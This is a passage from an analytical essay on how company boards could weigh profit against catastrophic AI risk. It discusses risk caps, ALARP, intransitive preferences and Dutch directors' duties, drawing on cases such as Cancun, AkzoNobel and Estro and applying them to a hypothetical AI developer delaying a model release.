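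Other industries have such numbers, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. British nuclear regulators regard a plant as unacceptable if its yearly risk of killing a member of the public is above one in 10,000, and as broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million. The invented board's cap of 0.2% allows a one in 500 chance of a far larger disaster.

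A cap fixed in advance makes it harder for directors to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable. But Koessler and colleagues point out that it also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. If the board in the example wanted to release immediately, it would only need the estimate lowered from 0.30% to 0.19%, and few outsiders could prove the new figure wrong. Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, largely because AI risk estimates are unreliable. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards.

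Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but they are only a proxy for them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that capability thresholds often leave out outside factors, such as who might want to attack. Many thresholds are also vague. Developers use phrases like "meaningful uplift" for help with biological weapons, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds such wording too imprecise to enforce consistently.

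Anterola and colleagues tried to derive numbers that every developer could use. For cyberattacks, they started from an estimate of $500 billion in cybercrime damage a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and chose many of the other inputs themselves for illustration. They calculated that public access to a model that could complete the simulated network attack could add about $68 billion of expected harm a year. The exact figure is unreliable, but the result stayed above their reference level of $1 billion across the whole range for cybercrime damage, so a rough estimate can be good enough when it is far from the cap. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number, which is a serious gap in a rule meant to prevent catastrophes.

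A cap also gives the board no reason to reduce risk further once an option falls below it, even if it is set at the right level. Suppose the developer could earn $1.21 billion with a risk of 0.19%. A 0.2% cap would lead the board to prefer this option to the three-month delay, adding $450 million of expected public harm for an extra $10 million of profit.

Safety regulators often deal with this by setting two limits. A company may never exceed the upper limit, and between the two it must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". This usually means reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The approach comes from a British safety law of 1974, and Koessler and colleagues report that the nuclear, aerospace and shipping industries have adopted it. If 0.10% and 0.19% both fell between the limits, the invented board would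 have to reject the 0.19% option, because avoiding $450 million of expected harm would cost only $10 million. It would not have to wait a year, because the $2.2 billion cost is grossly disproportionate to the $50 million benefit. This approach handles the example better than a simple cap, but it brings back some weighing, with a bias towards safety. Critics also find it vague and think it makes companies too cautious.

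Repeated decisions create a further problem because, as Huemer shows, two actions can each fall below a risk threshold while the pair exceeds it. With a cap of 0.2% per release, a developer could release two models that each carry a separate risk of 0.15%, for a combined risk of about 0.3%. Ten such releases would carry a combined risk of about 1.5%. A cap on the total risk over a year would prevent this, but the board would then have to divide the permitted risk among its models.

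### When small differences count as ties

Since risk estimates are rough, a board that ranks safety first might ignore small differences between them. This would stop it from spending $2.2 billion to cut the estimated risk by a hundredth of a percentage point. But it can also make the board's preferences circular, so that it prefers option A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Suppose the board treats any difference under 0.06 percentage points as a tie, and has these options:

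| Option | Risk | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20% | 3 |
| B | 0.15% | 2 |
| C | 0.10% | 1 |

A and B differ in safety by only 0.05 points, so the board treats them as equally safe and prefers A because it is more profitable. It prefers B to C for the same reason. But A and C differ by 0.10 points, which is too much to ignore, so the board prefers C because it is safer. It therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

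Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, called this kind of rule a "lexicographic semiorder". His example was an employer who hires the more intelligent of two applicants, or the more experienced one if their test scores are close. If the employer compares applicants two at a time, the order of the comparisons can determine who gets the job. The same is true of the board, so whoever chooses the order can get any of A, B and C. If the board compares A with B first, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with A and C, C wins and then loses to B.

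A company could also drift into danger this way. Tversky imagined a car buyer who starts with a basic model at $2,089 and keeps adding accessories that each seem cheap, until the price reaches $2,593. He would never have agreed to pay that at the start. Similarly, a board that begins with C could move to B and later to A, each time accepting a difference in risk it considers too small to matter.

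Tversky showed in experiments that some people do make choices that form cycles. In one, he picked eight Harvard students whose earlier choices suggested that they might do this, and gave them repeated choices between simple gambles. Six produced cycles, mostly where the rule predicted them. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) re-examined his data and more than 20 other studies, and argued that there was still no unambiguous evidence of such cycles. This dispute about how people behave doesn't affect the board's cycle, which follows from its rule.

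Tversky doubted that using such a rule was necessarily irrational. It saves effort and often gives a good answer, as long as nobody has designed the options to exploit it. But a company's managers decide which options reach the board, and they may strongly prefer one.

The board could avoid the cycle by comparing every option with the safest one. Only B is within 0.06 points of C, so the board would choose between B and C, and pick B for its profit. But if managers never mentioned C, B would become the safest option and the board would pick A. A fixed cap is harder to manipulate because each option passes or fails regardless of what else is on the list. A cap of 0.16%, for example, would rule out A even if managers left out C.

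### Do directors with several goals answer for none?

The economist Michael Jensen argued that directors with several goals are in practice accountable for none, because they can defend almost any decision as serving one of them. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2015), he proposed judging every trade-off between stakeholders by its effect on the company's long-run value, an approach close to enlightened shareholder value.

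Jensen is right about unguided weighing, because a board with no fixed weights could defend any of the three options in the release example. But his argument does not show that directors must have only one goal. Strict ranking and a weighted sum with a fixed weight both give directors two goals and still identify the best option, or a tie, in every case. A threshold rule leaves profit as the only thing to maximise and limits how directors may pursue it, much as the criminal law already does.

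Ranking is less successful at making directors accountable. Profit appears in audited accounts, but a 0.1% risk of disaster doesn't. If nothing goes wrong, nobody can tell from the outcome whether the board was careful or lucky. Outsiders can check whether the board obtained a risk estimate before deciding, who produced it and whether the chosen option was under the cap, but they can't easily check whether the estimate was right. Ranking therefore works better if the people who estimate the risk don't depend on the company's profits.

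Jensen's own test has a similar weakness. Long-run value is also missing from the accounts, and a board could claim that either an early release or a long delay would increase it. Even with a perfect measure of company value, the test would require the directors of the $100 billion company in the example to release at once, because its shareholders would bear so little of the harm.

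## How does the Dutch duty to act in the company's interest work?

Dutch directors must serve the company itself, rather than its shareholders or any other single group. They have to weigh different interests, but Dutch law gives them more guidance than the stakeholder models that Jensen criticised. The board normally aims for the lasting success of the business, and it may not harm the people involved more than that aim justifies. Judges give directors a lot of freedom in applying these rules, so a Dutch AI developer could probably delay a dangerous model over its shareholders' objections, as long as its board could explain how the delay helps the business.

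### The text of the duty

The Netherlands has two main kinds of company, the public company (NV) and the more flexible private company (BV). Article 2:129(5) of the Dutch Civil Code requires directors of an NV, in carrying out their task, to follow "the interest of the company and the business connected with it". Article 2:239(5) imposes the same duty on directors of a BV in identical words. "The company" is the legal person, and "the business" is the organisation of people and assets that it runs. Parliament added both paragraphs through the *Wet van 6 juni 2011 tot wijziging van boek 2* (Staatsblad, 2011), which took effect in 2013. Supervisory directors, who oversee the management board in the traditional Dutch two-board structure, have had the same written duty since 1976.

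The rule predates its current wording. In 1949 the Supreme Court heard a dispute about an iron foundry whose supervisory directors had issued so many new shares that the majority shareholder, a publisher called Misset, lost its majority. Misset argued that supervisory directors could not go against a majority shareholder's interests and wishes. The court disagreed and held that directors must put the company's interest first when it conflicts with any shareholder's. De Groot's *The Duty of Directors to be Guided by the Best Interests* treats the case as an early step towards boards that are largely independent of their shareholders.

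So Dutch law ranks the company's interest above each shareholder's. But this doesn't settle how directors should treat the groups whose interests bear on the company's. While the 2011 act was before the Senate, the responsible minister explained that directors weigh the interests of shareholders, employees and creditors, among others, and may not decide in advance that shareholders or employees will prevail (*Memorie van antwoord*, Eerste Kamer, 2011). The minister didn't mention the public, though the list was not exhaustive.

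### Two readings of the company interest

Dutch lawyers have long disagreed about whether a company can have an interest apart from the interests of the people in and around it. In 1964 the law professor J.M.M. Maeijer argued that it can, and described this as the company's interest in its own healthy existence, growth and survival, with a view to achieving its goal. P. van Schilfgaarde, another leading scholar, saw the company's interest as the outcome of directors weighing all the interests that come together in the company, with no separate company interest beyond that.

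Suppose a rival offers to buy an AI developer, take over its models and close it down. The shareholders would make a large profit, the staff would get better jobs, and creditors and customers would lose nothing. On Van Schilfgaarde's reading, the board should accept because no one involved would be worse off. Maeijer's reading would also require the board to count the loss to the company itself.

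Maeijer's reading could protect a company whose survival benefits nobody, while Van Schilfgaarde's gives directors no method for weighing interests. Maeijer complained that lumping all interests together hides how directors choose between them. He once teased supporters of the basic stakeholder model by calling it a "rommelpot", roughly a pot of odds and ends, as Timmerman (2024) recounts in *De Nederlandse variant van het stakeholdersmodel*. Timmerman agrees that the basic model gives directors little guidance, but thinks the Supreme Court improved on it in 2014.

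### The Cancun ruling

The case concerned a hotel in Mexico. Two Spanish families, Lliteras and Nicolau, built it through a Dutch BV called Cancun Holding II, which owned almost all of a Mexican company, Efesyde. By June 2009 each family's investment company held 46.5% of the Dutch company, and a third investor held 7%. Each shareholder nominated one director.

The hotel cost $140 million, and the families quarrelled over the costs. Efesyde needed more credit, but its bank first wanted it to clear its debt to the Nicolau company. On 1 July 2009 Efesyde did so by giving the Nicolau company new shares instead of money. The arrangement was supposed to be temporary, but it cut Cancun Holding II's stake in Efesyde from almost 100% to 22%.

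In October the Nicolau company took over the third investor's shares and so gained a majority in Cancun Holding II. In November Efesyde issued still more shares to the Nicolau company. The notice of the meeting about these shares appeared in a local Mexican newspaper, and the Lliteras company did not know about it. Cancun Holding II now held only 0.13% of Efesyde, so the Lliteras family's indirect share of the hotel had fallen from nearly half to less than 0.1%.

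The Lliteras company had already gone to the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears inquiries into how Dutch companies are run. In 2012 the judges found mismanagement, in particular because the board of Cancun Holding II had done too little to protect the Lliteras company's position. On 4 April 2014 the Supreme Court rejected the appeals and explained what directors must do.

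The court said that a company's interest depends on the circumstances, but if the company has a business, its interest normally lies in promoting the lasting success ("bestendig succes") of that business. The court did not define "success" or say how long "lasting" is.

Directors must also take care with the interests of everyone involved in the company or its business. This may require them to ensure that they do not harm those interests "unnecessarily or disproportionately" when serving the company. The board must therefore promote the success of the business, while its duty to the people around it is mainly to avoid such harm. For example, employees cannot insist on the highest possible wages, but the board may not impose a loss on them that the business doesn't need.

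In a joint venture, the shareholders' agreement to work together also helps determine the company's interest. If they agreed to be equal partners, keeping the balance between them may serve the company, and directors may owe special care to a partner whose stake is shrinking. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that a joint venture's interest is simply the interests of its shareholders.

In *Autonomie van het bestuur en haar grenzen voor en na de Cancun-uitspraak* (Verdam, Raaijmakers and colleagues, 2015), Raaijmakers objects that the court in the Cancun case treated the partners' nominees as if they ran a listed company and could set its strategy themselves. In a joint venture, he argues, the partners set the strategy by contract. Dorresteijn, in the same book, thinks nobody will ever be able to know in advance what the company interest requires. Both criticisms are fair, though Raaijmakers's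 matters most for companies with a few powerful owners, while Dorresteijn's applies to every board.

Sources give different reference numbers for the ruling. According to an English summary by TELFA, the Supreme Court issued four decisions that day, all involving Cancun Holding II. Their numbers are ECLI:NL:HR:2014:797, 799, 804 and 808. The ruling is usually cited as number 797, which also appears in the Dutch law reports as NJ 2014/286. Timmerman gives the same law-report reference but the number 829, which must be a mistake.

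### An interest in following the rules

The Cancun ruling seems to combine the two classic readings. Its standard of lasting success resembles Maeijer's idea of a company that flourishes and survives, and its duty of care brings in the separate interests that Van Schilfgaarde wanted directors to weigh. Wareman (2023) takes this view in *Het vennootschappelijk belang*, following a leading Dutch textbook.

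She also discusses the Cordial ruling of February 2023, about two companies on Curaçao, where the inquiry rules resemble the Dutch ones. The companies' director, a trust firm called Intertrust, issued shares under pressure from the 85% shareholder. This cut the other shareholder's stake from 15% to 0.0044% in one company and 0.0023% in the other. Intertrust relied mainly on what the majority shareholder told it about the terms. The lower court found mismanagement but let the share issue stand because cancelling it would not help the companies.

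The Supreme Court thought this too narrow. A company has its own interest in obeying the law, its articles of association and the procedures needed for good decisions, even if obeying them puts it at some disadvantage. Wareman concludes that the company interest cannot be merely the outcome of weighing other people's interests. But the court also treated the minority shareholder's interest as part of the company interest, which fits Van Schilfgaarde's reading at least as well as Wareman's.

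### Who decides on strategy?

A duty to serve the company would mean little if shareholders could overrule the board whenever they disagreed. In the Stork case, most shareholders of the industrial group Stork voted for a plan that its board refused to follow. The Enterprise Chamber ruled that setting the strategy is in principle a matter for the board, overseen by the supervisory board if there is one, and that shareholders can express their views by using their rights. The Dutch shareholders' association VEB (2024) notes that lawyers have often quoted this wording since.

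The Supreme Court took up the issue in 2007, when Barclays and a group of three other banks were competing to buy the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. ABN AMRO had agreed to sell its American unit, LaSalle, to Bank of America for $21 billion. On 3 May the Enterprise Chamber froze the sale until shareholders approved it. *The ABN AMRO Bank Case Revisited* explains that the judges thought good faith required shareholder approval in this case because the sale was linked to the rival bids for the whole bank, but did not think such a sale always needed approval.

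The Supreme Court overturned the order on 13 July 2007, confirming that the LaSalle sale did not need shareholders' approval, as ABN AMRO (2007) announced the same day. According to VEB's *Prestaties en waardering*, the court chose legal certainty. Boards and their trading partners need to know who can approve a deal, and a vague standard of good faith makes this hard to predict. However, the board's legal power to decide didn't guarantee that it had judged the bids well. VEB adds that the three banks stayed interested without LaSalle, and that shareholders eventually received about €10 billion more than the board had expected when it favoured Barclays.

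In 2010 the Supreme Court went further in a case about ASM International (ASMI), a maker of chip-production equipment. Investment funds with about a fifth of its shares complained about weak results and family ties in the management. The Enterprise Chamber found good reason to doubt the company's policies, but the Supreme Court set its decision aside. The board had talked to the investors, considered their arguments and rejected them on defensible grounds, taking into account the long-term interests of all those involved. It did not have to consult shareholders in advance on matters within its own powers, unless the law or the articles of association said otherwise. De Groot finds this too hard on investors and asks whether a board should at least have to consult them on major issues.

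However, shareholders of an NV must approve decisions that significantly change the company's identity, according to *Corporate Governance and Directors' Duties in the Netherlands* (Kersten, van der Wegen and Cremers, 2025). BVs have no such rule, though due care may require their boards to consult shareholders about far-reaching decisions.

### AkzoNobel turns down a bidder

In 2017 the American company PPG made three unsolicited proposals to buy the Dutch paint maker AkzoNobel. The last valued AkzoNobel at €26.9 billion, a premium of 39.7% over the earlier share price, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2017). AkzoNobel's boards rejected all three.

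The hedge fund Elliott wanted AkzoNobel to negotiate, and saw the chairman of the supervisory board, Antony Burgmans, as an obstacle. Elliott held only 3.25% of the shares, but assembled a group with the 10% needed to request a shareholders' meeting on his dismissal, as Fortune reported in *Activist investor Elliott heads to court to oust Akzo chairman* (2017). AkzoNobel refused to call the meeting, so Elliott asked the Enterprise Chamber to order one and to investigate the board's conduct.

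The judges refused to order the meeting. They found that the attempt to dismiss Burgmans was really a way to push AkzoNobel into talks with PPG rather than a response to his performance, in a passage quoted in ICIS's *Dutch court rejects AkzoNobel’s shareholder request to remove chairman* (2017). They treated the response to a bid as a matter of strategy, and therefore for the board to decide. *Rules of engagement* (2017), a note by the law firm BUREN, adds that a board has no general duty to negotiate with a bidder, although particular circumstances may create one. XBMA's *Dutch update AkzoNobel v Elliott* points out that the board can decide without consulting shareholders first but remains accountable to them. The judges also urged AkzoNobel to repair its relations with the activist shareholders.

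PPG withdrew on 1 June. The shareholders lost again in court that summer because the judges thought the shareholders should wait for a meeting on 8 September, at which the board would explain itself. Elliott then agreed to suspend its litigation for at least three months, according to Oxford Law Blogs' *The second episode in the AkzoNobel saga* (2017). AkzoNobel's directors had turned down a large, immediate gain for shareholders in favour of their own plan, and the court let them.

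### "Sustainable long-term value creation"

The Dutch Corporate Governance Code sets a similar goal for the boards of listed companies. The 2003 and 2008 editions referred to long-term value for shareholders, and the 2016 edition dropped the reference to shareholders. The current edition, from December 2022, makes boards responsible for "sustainable long-term value creation" and requires them to consider the company's effects on people and the environment. In the AkzoNobel case, the Enterprise Chamber linked the Code's long-term value creation to the duty to promote lasting success.

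Companies may depart from the Code if they explain why. But the Code can still influence a court's decision, because the Supreme Court held in ABN AMRO that it reflects general Dutch views of what is right and helps to determine how directors should behave. Kersten and colleagues add that courts also use it as a standard for unlisted companies. A revision in March 2025 requires boards to declare how much assurance their controls give over operational and compliance risks, so a listed AI developer would have to say publicly how well it controls some of its dangers.

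The Code still leaves directors to weigh interests, and the word "sustainable" rules out only some short-term strategies.

### A three-part test of proportionality

Martin van Ginneken and Levinus Timmerman proposed a more precise way to judge harm to others. They borrowed it from the principle of proportionality, which courts use to review governments. A board that wants to pursue a legitimate aim at someone's expense should answer three questions:

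1. Is the measure suitable for achieving the aim?
2. Is it necessary, or would a less harmful measure work as well?
3. Is the harm in proportion to the benefit?

The share issue of July 2009 in the Cancun case shows how this might work. Efesyde needed its bank's support, and turning the debt into shares was a suitable way to get it. Necessity is more doubtful, because the directors could perhaps have insisted on a binding promise to reverse the issue later. Without such a promise, the Lliteras family risked losing nearly all of its investment so that the hotel could borrow, which looks disproportionate. (One contributor to the 2015 book, Van Veen, is critical of the Supreme Court's decision on this first share issue, so not everyone would agree.)

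The test is a scholarly proposal, and the Supreme Court has not adopted it as a fixed procedure. But the words "unnecessarily" and "disproportionately" in the Cancun ruling closely match its last two questions. The necessity question is the most useful, because a board can often answer it without comparing the value of different people's interests. If two plans would serve the business equally well, the directors should choose the one that does less harm. The proportionality question again requires the board to decide how much weight each interest gets.

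### How the Enterprise Chamber reviews a board

An inquiry begins with a request from someone legally entitled to make one. In companies with issued capital of up to €22.5 million, shareholders need a tenth of that capital or shares with a nominal value of €225,000. According to papers of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the same thresholds applied more widely before a reform in 2013. In larger companies, 1% of the issued capital is now enough, or shares worth €20 million if the company is listed. Elliott could therefore request an inquiry with 3.25% of AkzoNobel, although it needed allies to request a shareholders' meeting.

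The company can also ask, and so can trade unions with members on its staff. The advocate general, who represents the public prosecution service at the court, can ask in the public interest. Customers, neighbours and works councils cannot ask unless the company has given them the right in its articles or by contract.

The procedure has two stages. If the judges see well-founded reasons to doubt the company's policy or conduct, they can appoint an investigator. If the investigator's report shows mismanagement, they can suspend or cancel decisions, dismiss directors, appoint temporary ones, place shares with a temporary holder or, as a last resort, dissolve the company. They can also order temporary measures at any point, as they did with the sale of LaSalle. In its 1990 Ogem ruling, which the Tweede Kamer quotes, the Supreme Court said the purposes of an inquiry are to restore healthy relations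 in the company, bring facts into the open, find out who is responsible for mismanagement, and deter it.

Article 2:9 of the Civil Code separately governs directors' liability to the company for damages. It requires each director to perform their duties to the company properly. Directors share liability for mismanagement, but a director is not liable if they are not seriously to blame and did not neglect to limit its consequences. A finding that the company was mismanaged therefore doesn't automatically make every director liable for damages.

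The judges are much more willing to examine how a board reached a decision than to replace its strategy with their own. In the Cancun and Cordial cases, they found mismanagement because directors had let one shareholder push another aside. In the ASMI and AkzoNobel cases, the boards had considered their shareholders' objections and rejected them for business reasons, and both boards kept control over strategy. The Enterprise Chamber interfered with strategy in ABN AMRO, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision within three months.

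### If a Dutch AI developer delayed a release

Suppose the developer in the earlier release example is a Dutch company. Its board wants to wait three months for safety tests, but a majority of shareholders votes to release immediately.

The board should first check that the decision is its to make. By default it is, because the timing of a major launch is part of the company's strategy. But the articles may let shareholders instruct the board. In an NV, these instructions can cover only the general lines of policy in areas the articles specify, while a BV's articles can go further.

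Timmerman argues that a board may set aside an instruction that it considers contrary to the company's interest. In his example, which is close to this one, shareholders order the board to give more weight to their financial interest and less to an expensive environmental policy. He acknowledges an opposing view that shareholders decide whether an instruction makes business sense and the board checks only whether carrying it out is lawful. If that view is right, the developer's board might have to release the model.

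A contract would be harder for the board to override. If the board has signed a shareholders' agreement that requires shareholders to approve its strategy, Timmerman thinks the board can usually ignore a refusal only when the shareholders are being plainly unreasonable. Start-up investors often negotiate such rights, so the contract could settle the dispute before anyone discussed safety.

If the decision belongs to the board, the directors would have to connect the delay with the lasting success of the business. They could make the usual business case for safety and would not have to prove that waiting is the most profitable choice. But they would need a reasonable explanation and some evidence, such as test results that point to a serious danger and a plan stating what the extra tests are meant to find out.

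The directors would then have to show that they were not harming shareholders unnecessarily. If the company could get the same gain in safety by releasing the model to a few vetted customers while testing it, a complete delay would be hard to defend. The harm to shareholders must also be proportionate to the gain in safety. A three-month delay that removes most of the danger and leaves the company profitable should meet this test, but a year's delay that adds almost no safety and causes a loss probably would not, especially if it threatened jobs or the company's ability to pay its debts.

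The directors would also need to follow a careful procedure. They should hear the shareholders' objections and answer them, even though they don't have to agree. Wareman advises boards to get independent advice on contested decisions and to keep a record of their discussions. Here, the record would include who estimated the risk, what the alternatives were and why the board rejected them. A director with a personal interest that conflicts with the company's, such as a large stake in a competitor, may not take part in the decision.

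The shareholders might respond by trying to dismiss the directors. Kersten and colleagues say directors must follow the company's interest even at that risk. But under special rules for some large companies, only the supervisory board can dismiss managing directors. These rules cover companies that for three years running have had at least €16 million in capital and reserves, a compulsory works council and at least 100 employees in the Netherlands. A frontier AI developer based there might well qualify.

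The shareholders could also ask for an inquiry, but they would probably lose if the board had done all this, because three months of lost income is a smaller sacrifice than the premium AkzoNobel's board turned down. Judges would probably give similar freedom to a board that considered the danger carefully and then released the model at once.

A delay that benefited only people with no connection to the company would be the hardest to justify. The Cancun ruling protects people involved in the company or its business, and someone on another continent who has never used the model might not qualify. Timmerman thinks a board can include interests of society, such as the environment, in its strategy, but he would still expect the directors to explain how giving an interest extra weight promotes the lasting success of the business.

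## Can a public interest come first under Dutch law?

A Dutch board can give public safety more weight than other interests, but it probably can't rank safety above the success of the business. Courts have accepted that some boards must consider a public interest, and a group of law professors proposed extending such a duty to every company. Neither the rulings nor the proposal requires directors to put the public first. Dutch law comes closest to a ranking in specific rules that forbid certain decisions, whatever the business would gain from them.

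### Extra weight, on one condition

In 2022 B.F. Assink and Timmerman returned to Maeijer's complaint about unguided weighing, in an article whose title asks who is sailing in an "empty vessel". Timmerman's own answer, in *De Nederlandse variant van het stakeholdersmodel*, is that a board may give a chosen interest extra weight if it can reasonably explain how this promotes the lasting success of the business. The board owes that explanation mainly to the shareholders' meeting and the works council, and to the Enterprise Chamber if there is an inquiry. It still owes a duty of care to everyone else involved.

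This is a form of weighing. A board that ranked the environment first would protect it even when that harmed the business, whereas Timmerman's board has to justify protecting it by the benefit to the business. He also writes that economic success is a condition for social success, so if anything comes first in his account, it is the business.

In the earlier release example, a board that gave public harm any weight between 0.8 and 44 would delay its model for three months, and a board that gave it more weight would wait a year. A Dutch board could probably defend a weight of 2 or even 10, because the company stays profitable after a three-month delay. It would struggle to defend a weight of 50, because waiting a year would turn a profit into a loss for almost no extra safety. So Timmerman lets the board choose the weight, but the company's lasting success limits how high that weight can be.

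Timmerman's condition may leave an AI developer's directors much room to protect the public. A disaster caused by the company's own model would probably destroy the business, so many precautions serve its lasting success. But the business case cannot justify spending more on safety than the company is worth, so the condition protects the public least against the worst outcomes, where the harm would far exceed that value.

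### Does any interest have standing priority?

A public interest usually cannot come first under Dutch law. According to *Developments in the recognition of stakeholder's interests in Dutch corporate governance*, a report by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, no single stakeholder interest generally prevails, so directors often have discretion in balancing stakeholders' interests.

P.W. Moerland, a professor of corporate finance, argued in ESB's *Primaat van het ondernemingsbelang* (2000) that the interest of the business itself should prevail even when shareholders' interests differ from it. He didn't think a shareholder's interest ranked above an employee's. A worker who learns skills useful at only one company also takes a risk, and usually can't leave as easily as a shareholder can sell. But Moerland thought companies need a yardstick, which in a market economy is usually profit or market value.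 A company that never earns the return investors demand won't survive on its own. On his view, the business comes first in law, but shareholder value still guides many of its decisions.

Others suspect that shareholders come first in practice. Winter, de Jongh and colleagues (2021), in *Naar een maatschappelijke zorgplicht voor bestuurders en commissarissen*, complain that Dutch boards invoke the stakeholder model to fend off activists and unwanted bidders but too often neglect it otherwise. They cite an index of the world's 1,200 largest listed companies, in which the Dutch companies' dividends rose from $7.3 billion in 2013 to $19.2 billion in 2019.

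These figures are weak evidence, as the five professors partly admit. Higher dividends can reflect lasting success, and some of the money pays pensions. The total for 2019 also included a very large special dividend from AkzoNobel, whose board had turned down PPG's bid two years earlier. But even if the professors are wrong about what happens in practice, none of these views puts the public first.

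### The Estro childcare case

In 2023 the Enterprise Chamber ruled that a public interest can help determine what a company's interest is. The case concerned Catalpa, later renamed Estro, the largest childcare company in the Netherlands. In August 2010 the private equity firm Providence bought it for about €521 million through a company called NCC. To pay for it, NCC borrowed €230 million from banks and €225 million from Providence, at 15% interest.

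In December NCC and Catalpa merged, which made the childcare business responsible for the money borrowed to buy it. NCC was to repay Providence in a single payment in 2019. With interest added to the debt each year, the €225 million would have grown to about €790 million by then. Losses reached more than €450 million, according to the law firm VBK, and the company went bankrupt in 2014.

Its bankruptcy trustee asked for an inquiry, and in May 2023 the judges found mismanagement. Geels and de Groot (2024) set out the reasoning in *Normering van private equity door de rechter*. The judges said that when a shareholder sells a company, the company's interest depends less on the price than on the lasting success of the business after the sale. They said the board should have kept asking whether a purchase financed by so much debt was compatible with that success.

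Childcare depended heavily on public money, through an allowance paid to parents. The judges found that the public interest in keeping good, affordable childcare available therefore also "coloured" Catalpa's company interest, and that its directors and supervisory directors had to take extra care.

The board told the employees' representatives that the merger would simplify the group's structure, but not that it would move the debt onto Catalpa. Several directors held shares in the seller's parent company, and others would receive a bonus if the sale went through. The judges found no sign that the supervisory directors had done anything about the merger beyond signing documents that lawyers had prepared.

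One argument on appeal was that the Enterprise Chamber should not have relied on the public interest in childcare. Assink, who had written about the empty vessel, was the procurator general advising the Supreme Court, and he disagreed. He cited the "economic reality" that Catalpa was the largest company in a sector that relied on public funding, and that this funding shaped how it made money. He found it natural to connect the public interest with both the company's interest and the care its directors owed. The Supreme Court rejected the appeals in June 2024 under a provision that lets it do so without giving full reasons, so it did not lay down its own rule about public interests.

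The Enterprise Chamber didn't rank childcare above returns to shareholders. It even accepted that a board may have to cooperate with a sale its shareholder wants, as long as the lasting success of the business guides the board. Because the directors had financial conflicts and had misled the employees, the judges could probably have found mismanagement without mentioning the public.

### Could the reasoning reach an AI developer?

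Loyens & Loeff expect the Estro ruling to matter most in sectors that depend on government funding, such as healthcare, education, housing and culture. A developer funded by private investment and subscriptions would fall outside that group, though one that earned most of its income from public contracts might not. Geels and de Groot read the case more broadly. They think the argument from economic reality could perhaps apply in more sectors, depending on the facts of each, and that it leaves room for new inquiry requests.

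An older case may suit AI better. Fortis was a large bank that got into trouble after taking part in the takeover of ABN AMRO. In 2012 the Enterprise Chamber ruled that the bank's board should have considered the general public interest in keeping Fortis going, as Winter and colleagues recount. The ruling rested on how much society depended on the bank. If hospitals and payment systems came to rely on one developer's models, that developer's position would look similar.

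But both rulings protect the public's interest in keeping a service running, and this could count against caution, since withdrawing a dangerous model would interrupt the work of every hospital that used it. Neither ruling covers people whom a service endangers, so a court would have to extend the reasoning to protect them. The extension seems modest, because it would be odd if directors had to consider strangers who might lose a service but could ignore strangers it might kill.

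Even if a court extended the reasoning, the Estro ruling suggests that the result would be a duty to take extra care. The developer's board would need good information about the danger and would have to discuss alternatives seriously, and its supervisory directors would have to do more than sign papers. The board could still choose an option other than the safest one.

### The 2020 proposal for a responsible company

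In 2020 Jaap Winter and several other law professors proposed changing directors' statutory duty. Directors would have to ensure that their company takes part in society responsibly, and supervisory directors would check that they did so. The professors also wanted the law to invite companies to state a purpose in their articles, and to require large companies to account more fully for their effects on society. Timmerman and others defended the proposal in 2021.

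The new duty would require boards to watch for harm to outsiders, including harm to the climate, and to prevent or limit it as far as reasonably possible. It is meant to keep directors from deciding in advance that financial returns come before people, communities and nature. That would rule out a standing priority for shareholders without creating one for the public. In a court dispute, judges would consider the duty alongside many other factors.

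Winter and colleagues summarise the objections before answering them. H.J. de Kluiver and W.A. Westenbroek saw too little evidence that the law needed changing, given the Cancun ruling and the Corporate Governance Code. They and A.J. Kaarls found the duty too vague for directors and judges. De Kluiver also expected more liability and more legal interference in business, and warned that a statement of purpose could become a marketing slogan. Westenbroek, Kaarls and P.F. van der Heijden preferred specific rules for specific sectors. Van der Heijden's objection was partly the opposite of De Kluiver's, since he thought the proposal was too little, too late.

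The authors' best reply is that those who use limited liability, a privilege a sole trader doesn't have, owe society something in return. They give the example of James Hardie, whose asbestos gave many of its workers cancer. The company moved the workers' claims into a separate Dutch NV with too little money, and the workers could not collect. An AI developer that could cause more damage than it could pay for poses the same problem.

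They are less convincing on vagueness. They compare their duty with the general Dutch rule on negligence, under which people must judge for themselves whether they may leave a cellar hatch open without a warning. They also expect courts to review the new duty with great restraint, perhaps even more than when reviewing the company interest. But the negligence rule has become clearer because injured people sue and judges decide their cases. With such restrained review, few rulings would explain what a responsible company must do, and an AI developer's board would learn little about how much testing is enough.

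They answer the objection about liability by pointing out that little would change. A director would be liable to the company only for serious personal fault, and only if the company itself had suffered a loss. If a developer recklessly released a model and people outside the company bore all the damage, the company might have nothing to claim from its directors. Those people could still sue under the ordinary rules on unlawful acts. These limits on liability should reassure directors, but they also make the duty a weak deterrent.

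The duty might be more useful as a defence. Directors could invoke it against an activist shareholder or a hostile bidder, provided they had also complied with it before the bidder arrived. Its proposers also suggested that listed companies set up a council of stakeholders, which would discuss the company's role in society with the board at least once a year and publish its advice in the annual report. An AI developer's council could warn against a release but would have no power to stop it.

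The authors said that they wanted both sector rules and the proposed change to directors' duties. Legislators cannot foresee everything, states often fail to act together, and established companies lobby against regulation. Rules will always leave directors some freedom, and the proposal concerns how they use it.

### What parliament and the government did

Two members of the lower house took up the idea within months. Sneller and Slootweg (2020), in *Motie van de leden Sneller en Slootweg*, asked the government to study how the law could require boards to consider all stakeholders' interests in a balanced way. The minister for legal protection confirmed in *Brief van de minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (February 2021) that the house had adopted the motion.

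The minister put the question to a group of academics and organisations representing business and investors. Most rejected a statutory duty of care towards society because they thought the Dutch stakeholder model already covered society's interests. In *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (June 2021), the minister supported more public reporting but declined to propose a national law. The European Commission was preparing its own rules on directors' duties, which might soon have made a Dutch law out of date.

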